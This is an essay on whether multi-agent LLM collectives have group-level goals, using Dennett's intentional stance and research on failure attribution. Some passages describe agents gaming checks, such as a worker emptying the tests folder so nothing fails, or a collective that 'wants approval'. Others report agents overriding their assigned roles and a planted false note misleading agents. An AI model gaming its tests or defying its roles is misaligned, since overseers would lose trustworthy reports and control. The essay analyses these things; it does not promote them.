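| Original, with a planner, two workers and a reviewer | The reviewer reports failing tests, the planner turns the report into a task and a worker writes the file. |
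| Four equal agents that claim tasks from a shared folder | One agent runs the tests, claims the repair and writes the file. |
| Original code, but with a new language model and rewritten prompts | A worker notices the gap and restores an old copy before the reviewer runs any tests. |

"The collective wants a finished library and will replace what is missing" is true of all three versions, but an explanation that mentions the planner's notes applies only to the first. Ascribing goals to the members doesn't help either, because the second version has no planner or reviewer.

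Dennett made a similar point about individuals. Lancaster University's course notes *Instrumentalism 2* describe three cases of the same intentional system: Mary, a person; Ruth, who copies Mary's design; and Sally, who simulates Mary with a different design. We can use the same beliefs and desires to predict all three, but a prediction from Mary's design would apply to Ruth and not to Sally. Dennett wrote that predictions from the design trump predictions from beliefs and goals, but that the extra power requires more calculation and brings "a loss of portability".

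For an engineer, portability is useful mainly when a system is about to change. Even with full access to the original date library, she can't tell what the version with four equal agents will do. Once she has built it, she can read its code, prompts and logs to explain the repair. A defender of the redundancy argument may say that this is all she needs, but she would then have three separate explanations and no account of why they all end with the file back in place, which was the scientists' problem with the red strings. She also can't use this method on a version that nobody has built yet, because it has no logs.

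A goal may not carry over, though. If the new language model ignores failing tests, the file may stay missing, and the engineer will find this out only by trying the model. Some goals also carry over better than others. If the tests contain no leap years, all three versions may stop while the library still mishandles them. "It wants approval" would then predict the behavior of all three versions correctly, while "it wants a correct library" would be wrong about each one.

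A simpler explanation of why the versions agree is that the same engineer wrote them all and wanted a finished library each time, which would make the goal hers. Some of the philosophers in the fable similarly say that Al and Bo had in a sense been inside the boxes all along.

Dennett answered with another thought experiment. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen and build a robot to carry and protect your body until 2401. You can't foresee what will happen, so the robot has to form its own plans and bargain with other people's robots. It may pursue projects that are bad for you, perhaps because another robot persuaded it to. Dennett argued that if you insist the robot's goals are still only yours, you should also say that your own goals are only those of your genes, because natural selection designed you to preserve those genes.

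This is a good reason not to dismiss a system's goal just because the system is an artifact, but it gives us little reason to ascribe a goal to the date library. Dennett himself contrasted the robot with simpler survival machines, such as plants, which we can regard as mere survival machines without leaving any patterns in their behavior unexplained. By the same standard, we can explain the date library's behavior from what the engineer wanted and how well she wrote it down. We would have more reason to ascribe a goal to a collective if it persistently pursued something its engineers had not asked for, and continued to do so after they replaced some of its members.

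### Does a group agent vanish when its logs are published?

Suppose a company runs a collective of AI systems in secret, and outsiders predict its behavior best by treating it as a single agent. The company then publishes the code, prompts and logs, and outsiders can predict the collective better from those. If being an agent depends on the observer's best model, the collective stopped being an agent once outsiders had a better model, even though nothing about the collective itself changed.

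Dennett's early work invites this objection, because in 1971 he counted something as an intentional system only relative to how an observer predicts it. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that his treatment of the lectern adds to the problem. If the lectern has no beliefs because we can predict it without them, the Martians could say that we have no beliefs either, because they can predict us without them too.

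In *True Believers*, Dennett admitted that he had sometimes encouraged this reading, but he rejected it. He thought it would be intolerable if something were a believer to one observer but not to a cleverer one. He argued that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. So the collective doesn't change at noon, and predictions from its goals are as accurate as they were in the morning, though the outsiders have less use for them.

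This answer requires a new reason to exclude the lectern, since ascribing beliefs to it also gives correct predictions. *Real Patterns* suggests that the reason is the length of the description. "It stays where it is" is already about as short as a description can be, and adding beliefs and desires makes it longer. With a collective of several hundred agents, a goal may replace many pages of detail, however much of the log the observer has read.

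How real this makes the goal is still disputed. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far *Real Patterns* is committed to realism, and proposes a stricter test based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short computer program should be able to do the interpreting. A scheme for reading goals off the date library would presumably fail this test if it needed a special clause for every run.

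Data also contain many patterns, so we need some way to tell which of them matter, a problem the philosopher of science McAllister raised about scientific data in general. Dennett accepted that two people could ascribe different beliefs and desires to the same person, disagree about some important predictions, and both predict well over the long run. He thought there might then be no further fact about which of them was right. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agreed that if no evidence settles which of two things an animal believes, we shouldn't suppose that one of them must be the true answer. A commenter on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* objected to drawing conclusions about what exists from what we can know, since even if we could never know that the sky is blue, it wouldn't follow that there is no fact about its color.

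This disagreement may matter less for AI collectives than for people. If one observer thinks the date library's collective wants a correct library and another thinks it wants approval, the first will keep losing bets about leap years to the second. Dennett's indeterminacy arises only if neither observer can learn anything from the pattern of wins and losses, and here the first observer can. An engineer with full access can also learn more by writing new tests.

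None of this makes group-level goals more useful to the engineer. Dennett's reply shows at most that the goals still exist once she has the logs, and she could accept that without ever mentioning them.

### Could we say the same thing without mental terms?

Some philosophers in the fable accept the regularity but deny that it has anything to do with truth. They say the red strings share a very complicated syntactic property, one that depends on how the symbols are arranged and not on what they mean. In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) agreed that there must be such a property, because the boxes are computers and respond only to the arrangement of symbols. But he called it "godforsaken and utterly inscrutable" and invited readers to try describing it without mentioning meaning. Nobody has any idea how to write the syntactic rule, although young children can easily make up true sentences.

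This works well against people who want to describe the strings by their arrangement alone, but less well against someone who offers a functional description, which says what a system does and what its parts are for. For the date library, such a description might be "The loop runs until the tests pass and the documentation is complete, and the agents change whatever files are in the way." That is about as short as a statement of the group's goal and covers all three versions. It also belongs to the design stance, which Dennett allowed at many levels of abstraction.

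Dennett added that the fable's lesson applies to more than meaning. It is just as hard to say what all the sounds we hear as an English "r" have in common physically, or all the things we see as red. So we may need a higher-level vocabulary to state a regularity, but that vocabulary doesn't have to refer to beliefs and goals.

Attributing beliefs to a collective becomes more useful when it acts on false information. Suppose someone leaves a false note in the shared files saying that the time-zone file is now in another folder. The agents will probably look in that folder before they write a new file. We couldn't predict this from the functional description alone. We could improve the description by adding that the agents store information, rely on some of it, and use it to draw conclusions about what to do next.

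In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett argued in effect that such additions bring the intentional stance back. Information can't guide a system merely by being stored in it, just as a person who owns the Encyclopaedia Britannica but can't read English doesn't know what is in it. We have to suppose the system has the information much as a believer does. If we then predict its behavior by asking what would be sensible given this information and its goals, it doesn't matter whether we speak of beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots".

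This is a strong reply in defense of attributing beliefs and goals, but it doesn't show that they must be attributed to the group. An engineer can explain the search by saying that the worker who read the note believed it and wanted to find the file. Her only reason to attribute beliefs and goals to the group comes from comparing versions in which the members change but the result stays the same, and a functional description of the loop may explain this equally well.

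## What do code, prompts and logs reveal about a collective?

The third premise of the redundancy argument is that code, prompts and logs contain enough information to predict and explain what a collective's members do. The corresponding claim about Dennett's chess program is easy to accept, because the program's rules determine its move. The engineer who runs the date library has much more to read, but none of it describes the workings of the language model that writes every plan, file and verdict in her system.

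### What the code settles

The engineer can safely predict from the controller which agent acts when, which text each agent receives and the latest point at which a run can end. But these predictions leave out most of what she wants to know. The planner will return two tasks, and those tasks could be anything a model can write. The number of rounds depends on the reviewer's verdicts, which may differ between runs even when the files are the same.

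Other collectives leave more decisions to the models. According to Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026), OpenAI's developer tools let a programmer either fix which agent acts next or leave that choice to the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, an experimental feature lets agents message one another directly and share a list of tasks. When the model chooses who acts next, the code doesn't show which agent that will be, so an engineer has to predict the model's choice.

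The arrangement of the agents may still show what kind of failure to expect. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that had to produce a probability together. When they criticized one another as equals, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. When they worked in sequence, later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether earlier agents had found real evidence. The paper concludes that predicting the most likely type of failure from a configuration's specification alone "appears feasible". A few cases explained after the fact are weak evidence for that conclusion. But in the similar case of the date library, the engineer could predict from the reviewer's prompt that the leap-year fault would survive.

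### Prompts as descriptions of an agent

The reviewer's prompt includes the sentence "Do not edit any file." The engineer could enforce this in code by giving the reviewer no tool for editing files. She would then know that it can't edit one, whatever it writes. If she relies on the sentence instead, she has to assume that the model will understand it and comply, much as she would predict a colleague's behavior from his instructions.

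The difference matters when an agent doesn't comply. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) discusses ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. The CPO agent sometimes ended a conversation without the CEO agent's agreement, so assigning the roles in prompts wasn't enough to enforce them. When the researchers changed the workflow to give the CEO the final say, the rate of completed tasks rose by 9.4 percent.

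Such cases were rare, however. Across 1,642 runs of seven systems, Cemri and colleagues put the prevalence of agents disobeying their roles at 1.5 percent and of agents failing to follow task requirements at 11.8 percent. An engineer who expects agents to follow their prompts will usually be right about their roles and somewhat less often about their task requirements.

The planner's prompt is part of the design, but the engineer predicts how the planner will respond to it by ascribing beliefs and goals to the planner. To predict which tasks it will write after reading "both failures involve dates before 1970", she has to ask what would be sensible for someone who has read that comment and wants the tests to pass. These are the steps of Dennett's intentional strategy. A defender of the design stance may object that she merely assumes the planner does its job, since following instructions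 is what a language model is for, just as multiplying is what a multiplier is for. But a multiplier's job and its two inputs determine its output, while knowing that the planner's job is to turn complaints into tasks isn't enough to predict which tasks it will write.

Engineers described groups of machines in intentional terms long before they built agents on language models. Horn, Hallin and colleagues (2013), in *Intentional State-Ascription in Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that people regularly describe the agents in such systems in terms of goals, beliefs and desires. Members of the same research group at the University of Idaho worked on fleets of autonomous underwater vehicles. Ray, O'Rourke and Edwards (2009), in *Using collective intentionality to model fleets of autonomous underwater vehicles*, treated fleets as collectively intentional, roughly, as groups that can intend things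 together. They associated this approach with more flexible organization, better coordination and more efficient sharing of knowledge. Hallin, Taheri and colleagues (2011), in *Architecture and applications of language-centered intelligence for unmanned underwater vehicles*, proposed that each vehicle also use the language the vehicles communicate in to anticipate events and reason about hypothetical situations.

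Modeling a fleet in this way comes close to taking the intentional stance toward the whole group while designing it. But the benefits are for the people who build the fleet, and they don't show that someone who has the finished design will predict the fleet better by ascribing intentions to it. If the builders wrote a shared intention into the design, a reader will find it there, just as the engineer finds the variable `goal` in her controller.

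### What training adds

Full access doesn't include the model's weights. With them, the engineer could run the model herself, but she couldn't read them as a design. Programmers write a controller line by line and can say what each line is for, whereas a training program adjusts the weights until the model's outputs improve, and no document explains what each number does.

Researchers can recover some of what goes on inside a model. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open models logs of failed runs and asked each model which step had caused the failure. They also recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, and trained a simple formula called a linear probe to identify the step from those numbers alone. With the best of three prompting methods, the largest model,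 Qwen 7B, named the right step in 14 percent of the shorter logs and 7 percent of the longer ones. The probe identified it in 48 percent of the shorter logs and 29 percent of the longer ones.

The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that attended most to the failing step and the parts that contributed most to the written answer. Linking the two while the model was running raised Qwen 7B's own score on the shorter logs to 30 percent. So these models contained information that someone who read only their answers would have missed.

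These results are for small models, and judging by the percentages, the test sets contained only 63 shorter and 28 longer logs. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and had training examples with the right step marked. An engineer who wanted to know whether a worker tends to skip documentation would need another probe and another set of examples, so the method is far from providing a list of everything the worker is inclined to do.

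Some of these inclinations concern other agents. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in interviews in September 2026 that the company now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for messaging one another and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone. Messages from other agents disrupted their work, and they seemed to prefer working by themselves. Brown said multi-agent behavior is very difficult to train. He attributed OpenAI's success mainly to more general and powerful models and did not say what else had changed.

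Understanding AI contrasts today's agents, which can create their own structure to suit the task, with a slide from OpenAI's 2025 developer conference that showed agents in a strict hierarchy. If that is right, two collectives could run on identical orchestration code and still divide work very differently, because one company trained its model with other agents and another did not. An engineer could not find the reason in the orchestration code.

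Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes an informal test that suggests how large such differences can be. Researchers put ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol against ten running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When a faulty tool stopped agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents diagnosed the problem and shared workarounds, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. In another game, the researchers thought the GPT agents behaved more like a hive, while the Claude agents had a single leader but made decisions fairly democratically. The GPT team won six of seven matches. Seven matches are too few to say much about either model, and nobody has shown that multi-agent training caused the difference.

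Training is designed too, so full access should arguably include a record of it. That would help, but few people who run a collective could get the record from the company that made the model. It also wouldn't settle what a worker will do, because knowing which behavior earned rewards isn't enough to determine which habits the model acquired as a result. Even a developer such as OpenAI would have to test the trained model to find out.

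### When the log is complete but the cause is unclear

Suppose a run of the date library ends in approval, but the library gets time zones wrong. The log shows that worker B wrote the wrong offsets in round 3 and that the reviewer approved in round 4 without running the tests that would have caught them. The log contains every message and tool call, but it doesn't settle which step caused the failure.

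Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, would blame worker B. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it and any later mistakes would have made the run succeed, and they choose the earliest if several qualify. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the reviewer, because they hold that a failure isn't inevitable while a later agent still has the job of catching the mistake. Both definitions are reasonable, but a log doesn't record what would have happened otherwise or whose job it was to prevent the failure.

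Zhang and colleagues tested how well people and language models can find decisive mistakes. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer real-world questions. Three experts spent 84 hours in total marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their answers and settled those by discussion. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, look for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake.

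When GPT-4o received the whole log, it was best at naming the agent that made the decisive mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5 percent. It was best at naming the step when it read the log one step at a time, but its accuracy averaged only 14.2 percent. On the shorter logs, picking a step at random would have been right 19 percent of the time, more often than GPT-4o was with the whole log. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero. They were better at finding a general weakness, and each correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive mistake across all of one system's failures.

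People can also agree quite well on what kind of failure a log shows. Cemri and colleagues developed a list of 14 kinds from 150 logs that averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The list includes repeating completed steps and failing to notice that the task is finished. After several rounds of refining the definitions, three experts labeled logs independently and reached an agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

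Knowing the kind of failure doesn't always help assign blame, though. In one of their examples, a phone agent didn't tell its supervisor the required username format, the supervisor didn't ask, and the login failed repeatedly. The experts' label, "information withholding", describes the exchange well, but an engineer would still have to decide whether to rewrite the phone agent's prompt, the supervisor's, or both.

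Zhang and colleagues' logs contained what the agents wrote but often not what they had received, so their test fell short of full access. Chen and colleagues came much closer. For 220 failures of three systems, they let a model search each agent's complete input, the prompts, the tools and the code, and asked it to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. With all this material, the model found the step in 30 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent when it had only the agents' outputs. Removing the inputs lowered accuracy the most, to 19 percent, while removing the prompts, code and other design information lowered it to 23 percent. When the model could also restart a run from a chosen point and see what changed, accuracy rose to 33 percent.

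Newer models do better on Zhang and colleagues' question. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of current commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step in 52 percent of the shorter logs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39 percent of the longer ones.

| Source and test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
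| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full access | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full access and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra, shorter logs | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, longer logs | 78.6% | 39.3% |

The rows come from different logs and methods, so only Chen and colleagues' three rows are directly comparable. Even so, a model that reads everything picks the wrong step about half the time or more.

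It isn't clear how much of the difficulty comes from having several agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its evaluation because models already identify nearly all the failing steps in them. But one of Chen and colleagues' three systems had a single agent, and with full access the model did no better on that system's failures than on the other two systems' failures.

### Would better tools close the gaps?

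A defender of the design stance can point out that these are limits of current tools. Scores have risen quickly since 2025, and Chen and colleagues' results show that fuller records and replays help. The tests may also have made the task look harder than it is. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that a failure often has several defensible explanations, and that earlier claims about what models can't do came largely from benchmarks that accept only one. If one judge blames worker B and another blames the reviewer, a benchmark like Zhang and colleagues' will count the second judge as wrong, though the engineer would probably want both explanations.

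Some failures have no decisive step for a tool to find. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied runs in which a single agent served a simulated airline or retail customer. They replayed 596 failures to find the first action that put the goal out of reach, but such an action existed in only 66 (11 percent). In the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible. For these, the researchers adopted the convention of labeling the point where the agent gave up. That point was so often the last step that always naming the last step was right in 67 to 96 percent of cases. A high score on such a test may therefore be weak evidence that a tool understands the log.

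This finding helps the defender more than it hurts. If no single action made a failure inevitable, that is a fact about the run, which the researchers discovered by replaying it. They needed to know what the customer had asked for, but they didn't need to ascribe a goal to anything else.

The researchers also found that a language model reading the transcripts could judge whether the agent had succeeded no better than chance, partly because successful and failed runs could end with the same polite message. A warning score based on the agent's activations was higher for a failed run than for a successful one 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For failures without any tool error, this fell to 62 percent. The transcripts therefore left out information about the agent's success, and the researchers recovered some of it by examining the model's internal mechanism.

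The promise of better tools is a less convincing defense of premise 3 today. An engineer deciding this afternoon whether to restart the date library can't use a probe that somebody may build in two years. For now, she ascribes beliefs and goals to the planner, the workers and the reviewer instead.

But this supports ascribing goals to the members before ascribing them to the group. She can't read from the code what a particular model will write when it receives a particular text, and "the planner wants the tests to pass" is a direct answer to that question. "The collective wants a finished library" would not have helped her decide whether to blame worker B or the reviewer. None of the attribution experiments tested whether ascribing a goal to the group helps. Chen and colleagues' model found more of the decisive steps when they gave it the correct answer to the original task, 30 percent rather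 than 26, but that answer is information about what the user wanted.

Multi-agent training complicates this slightly. If OpenAI rewards its models for achieving objectives together, a worker may behave as though it wants the team to succeed, not just to complete its own task. It might then warn the other worker about a broken test even if its prompt doesn't include an instruction to do so. The engineer can explain the warning by saying that the worker wants the team to finish the library. Although this explanation mentions the team, it still attributes the goal to the worker.

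## Do random outputs defeat prediction from the design?

The engineer who runs the date library can't work out from her code and prompts exactly what the planner will write, partly because of chance. If she runs the collective twice from the same starting files, she may get different plans, different code and a different number of rounds. Chance makes single outcomes hard to predict by any method, so it doesn't show that the system can't be predicted from its design or that ascribing goals to it is the only method left.

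### How a language model picks its next token

A language model produces text one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary by how well that token would continue the text so far, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It usually picks at random according to these probabilities, so a token with a probability of 20 percent comes up about one time in five.

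Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favors the tokens with the highest scores. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … ), with one term in the sum for each token in the vocabulary.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a simplified example in which a customer-service agent chooses among four tokens, each standing for an action. The tokens' scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

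| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask a question | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature zero the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software normally just takes the token with the highest score.

An unlikely token may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it can change which tool the agent calls, and therefore what the agent reads next and everything it does afterwards. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a database query retrieves "active" records in one run and "active" or "pending" records in another.

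The computer makes the draw using an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers, so the draw isn't strictly random. Two copies of a model given the same text, settings and seed will produce the same output, provided their arithmetic also agrees to the last digit.

### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

On a busy server, the arithmetic often differs between runs of the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they named Feynman's birthplace, where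 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher. So the date library's planner may write a different plan because more people were using the same server.

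When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same fix into SGLang, a program for running language models.

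An engineer who rents a model from another company can't install this fix on its servers. She may not be able to set the temperature either, since some leading models may no longer accept that setting, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026). Even if she removed all the randomness, she would know only that a second run under the same conditions would match the first, and she would still have to do the first run to see what happens.

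### Replaying the last run and predicting the next one

Engineers can reproduce a past run without making the model deterministic, by recording the model's outputs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. To replay a run, the tool returns the saved outputs instead of calling the model. In a test on six recorded failures, 20 replays all matched the original runs. The agents were tiny, with three steps each and simulated models, so the test shows that the replay mechanism works but not how well it would work on a large collective.

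The tool can also replay part of a run and run the rest live. In one of the six failures, an agent was asked to trade about $1,000 of shares but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. An engineer can feed the model's recorded order into a new version of the trading tool and check that the new version blocks it.

A replay shows her what happened last time and can show whether a repair would have helped, but it doesn't show what the collective will do next time. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another recorder, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as "a new experiment", because the companies that host models keep changing them.

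Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often the same failure returns when a failed run is repeated. They collected 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks, all at temperature zero. When they reran a task from scratch, the same failure returned in 68 percent of attempts. When they replayed the record up to the step where the failure began and let the system continue live, it returned in 81 percent. The recorded part matched the original every time, but the live part still varied. In one case, three replays with the same beginning ended in three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia's server answered a request in the original run but refused it in the replay.

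Successes were less stable. The researchers repeated each of 54 successful runs three times, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. Someone who had read the complete log of a success and predicted another would have been wrong slightly more often than right. This is partly because the tasks were hard: at least 536 of the original 600 runs had failed, so some of the successes were probably lucky. But a log doesn't show how lucky a run was, which limits what full access provides.

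### Randomness doesn't favor goals

Someone who knows how a roulette wheel is built can predict how often the ball will land on red, though nobody can predict where it will land on a given spin. A European wheel has 37 pockets of equal size, 18 of them red, so red should come up in about 48.6 percent of spins. Supposing that the wheel wants red doesn't help to predict a single spin. An observer who ascribes goals to the date library's collective has the same trouble with single outcomes as the engineer does. He expects it to restore a deleted file but can't say which worker will do it.

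The engineer can't calculate how often the collective will produce each outcome by counting possibilities, as she could count the pockets on a roulette wheel, because there are too many. Suppose that each round involves three two-way choices, such as whether the planner starts with the tests or the documentation. Over 20 rounds, those 60 choices create 2⁶⁰ possible paths, or about 10¹⁸. Checking a billion paths a second would take more than 36 years. She can still estimate the frequencies by running the system many times.

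She doesn't need to check them. If she runs the collective 200 times and 180 runs end in approval, her estimate is 90 percent, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2 percentage points. The number of possible paths doesn't appear in this formula. What matters is that the runs are independent and that the next run takes place under the same conditions, with the same version of the model.

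Rare outcomes are a much bigger problem. Suppose that in 1 run out of 10,000, a worker empties the tests folder, so that no test can fail. The engineer's 200 runs have a 98 percent chance of missing this. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, she needs about 30,000 runs (the n at which 1 − 0.9999ⁿ reaches 0.95). If each run cost as much as Carlini's compiler, they would cost $600 million in total.

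An observer who thinks the collective wants approval might suspect this trick without having seen it, which would be useful. So might someone who reads the reviewer's prompt and wonders what happens if the folder is empty. Neither could tell from this whether the trick will happen once in 10,000 runs or once in ten.

### Is running the system a prediction from its design?

One could object that an engineer who counts approvals isn't taking the design stance, because she could count them without reading any of the prompts, just as a gambler can count reds at roulette without examining the wheel.

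The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if we can derive it from the rules for the system's parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. If the rules involve chance, he counts each chance event as an external condition, so the definition can also cover agents that draw their tokens at random.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Dennett also used. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has five cells on. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to let it run, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. His definition doesn't depend on human limitations, because even a vastly more powerful calculator would have to go through the steps.

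Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* contrasts simulation with "short-cut" derivations, such as a formula that gives the result directly. If bacteria double every generation and none die, one bacterium will have 2³⁰ descendants after 30 generations, and we can calculate this without tracking each bacterium. Nobody has such a formula for the date library.

Simulating the Game of Life and calculating a chess program's move from its rules both clearly use the design. The date library is a mixed case. The engineer can follow the controller's code line by line, but whenever the code calls a model, she has to experiment by calling the model herself and seeing what it returns.

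She isn't taking the intentional stance either, since she never has to assume that the collective is rational. With the code, the prompts and permission to call the model, she can predict, without mentioning a group-level goal, how often runs will end in approval, which is what matters for the redundancy argument.

Rerunning is less useful for explanation. Bedau concedes that a simulation can be too detailed for anyone to understand and can hide a simpler explanation that would apply to many systems. The engineer doesn't learn from her 200 runs why nine in ten succeed. If she rewrites the reviewer's prompt, she will need to do another 200.

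But she may not always need a full simulation. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that the lack of a computational shortcut rules out only predictions that meet the highest standards of precision. Scientists usually accept less precision. A rough rule that doesn't refer to goals, such as "runs with more than five failing tests after round 10 rarely get approved", could be good enough for deciding when to stop a run.

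### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, states that for any property of behavior that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it. This may seem to show that nobody can predict a program's behavior from its code.

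The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose we had a perfect checker for whether a program ever prints "approved". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "approved". The new program prints the word if and only if P stops, so our checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

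This doesn't make any particular program unpredictable. The date library's controller counts its rounds and stops at 20, so anyone can see that its loop will end as long as each agent call ends. Tabatabaei Ghomi makes the same point about the halting problem, which rules out a single method that works for every case, though there can still be many methods that each work for a large number of cases.

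Rice's theorem also gives us no reason to prefer ascribing goals over predicting from the design. It rules out any mechanical procedure that always predicts every program's behavior correctly, including one that ascribes goals. If ascribing goals is right only most of the time, it has to be compared with design-based methods that are also right most of the time.

### Different paths to the same result

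The better evidence for goals is that a system reaches the same result by different random paths and finds a new path when someone blocks the old one. If 180 of the engineer's 200 runs end with a finished library and no two take the same route, the log of one run explains only that run, but the description "the collective wants a finished library" applies to all 180. Dennett's point that such descriptions carry over from one design to another therefore also applies to repeated runs of a single design.

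But reaching the same result isn't enough. A marble will roll to the bottom of a bowl wherever we release it. If we build a low wall across the bowl, though, the marble will stop against it because it can't go around.

The engineer can try something similar with the date library. Suppose that in most runs a worker restores the time-zone file from an old copy. She can replay a run up to that point, remove the old copies, let the agents continue live, and repeat this 200 times. If nearly all the runs still end with the file in place because the workers now write a new one, the collective is doing something the marble can't. If most runs fail, "it restores old copies" describes its behavior better than "it wants a finished library".

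Even recovery from a disturbance doesn't have to involve a goal. Bedau describes a computer model by Norman Packard in which simple agents search for food and pass on their genes with random mutations. In one version, the mutation rate was itself a gene that could evolve. In repeated simulations, it fell to roughly the same range, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. When the researchers scrambled every agent's genes for finding food, the mutation rate rose sharply while the population learned to feed itself again, and eventually returned to its old level.

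Bedau explains this by natural selection. A population benefits from experimenting when it has lost its useful habits, and from keeping its habits once it has found good ones. The explanation is about the whole population, but it doesn't require the population to want anything.

The date library's loop provides a similar explanation. The reviewer rejects the work until the tests pass, so runs that end in approval end in much the same state however they got there. To show that a group-level goal adds something, we would need to see the collective get around obstacles in ways we wouldn't expect from either the loop or the agents' individual goals.

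## Can interaction give a group goals that its members lack?

Some safety researchers expect that interaction can give a group goals that its members lack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* repeats a 2025 warning by Hammond and colleagues that groups of AI agents could develop "goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". If a group did, an engineer could know what every member wanted and still not know what the group wanted. But the redundancy argument would fail only if she could also use the group's goal to predict or explain something.

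It is easy to build a group that takes a position none of its members holds. Suppose the three agents that voted on a change to the date library now answer three questions about it, and the orchestration code counts the votes on each question separately and accepts the change if every question gets a majority of "yes" answers.

| | Are the tests adequate? | Is the documentation complete? | Is the code fast enough? | The agent's own conclusion |
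|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The group accepts a change that all three agents would reject, so a colleague who says the group wants the change attributes to it a desire that no member has. But as with the simpler votes, the agents' votes and the rule already determine the outcome.

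### The member-level rival

A group-level goal is indispensable only if it predicts the collective's behavior better than either the design or the members' own goals. To predict from the members' goals, the engineer ascribes beliefs and goals to each agent, checks the logs to see what each has read, and predicts what each will do next. She then adds the predicted messages and files to what the other agents have to read, and repeats the process.

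Philip Pettit, who co-wrote *Group Agency*, argued in 2014 that a group's behavior alone doesn't warrant treating it as an agent. His reason, which is close to Rupert's, is that the members' beliefs and desires can already explain what the group does.

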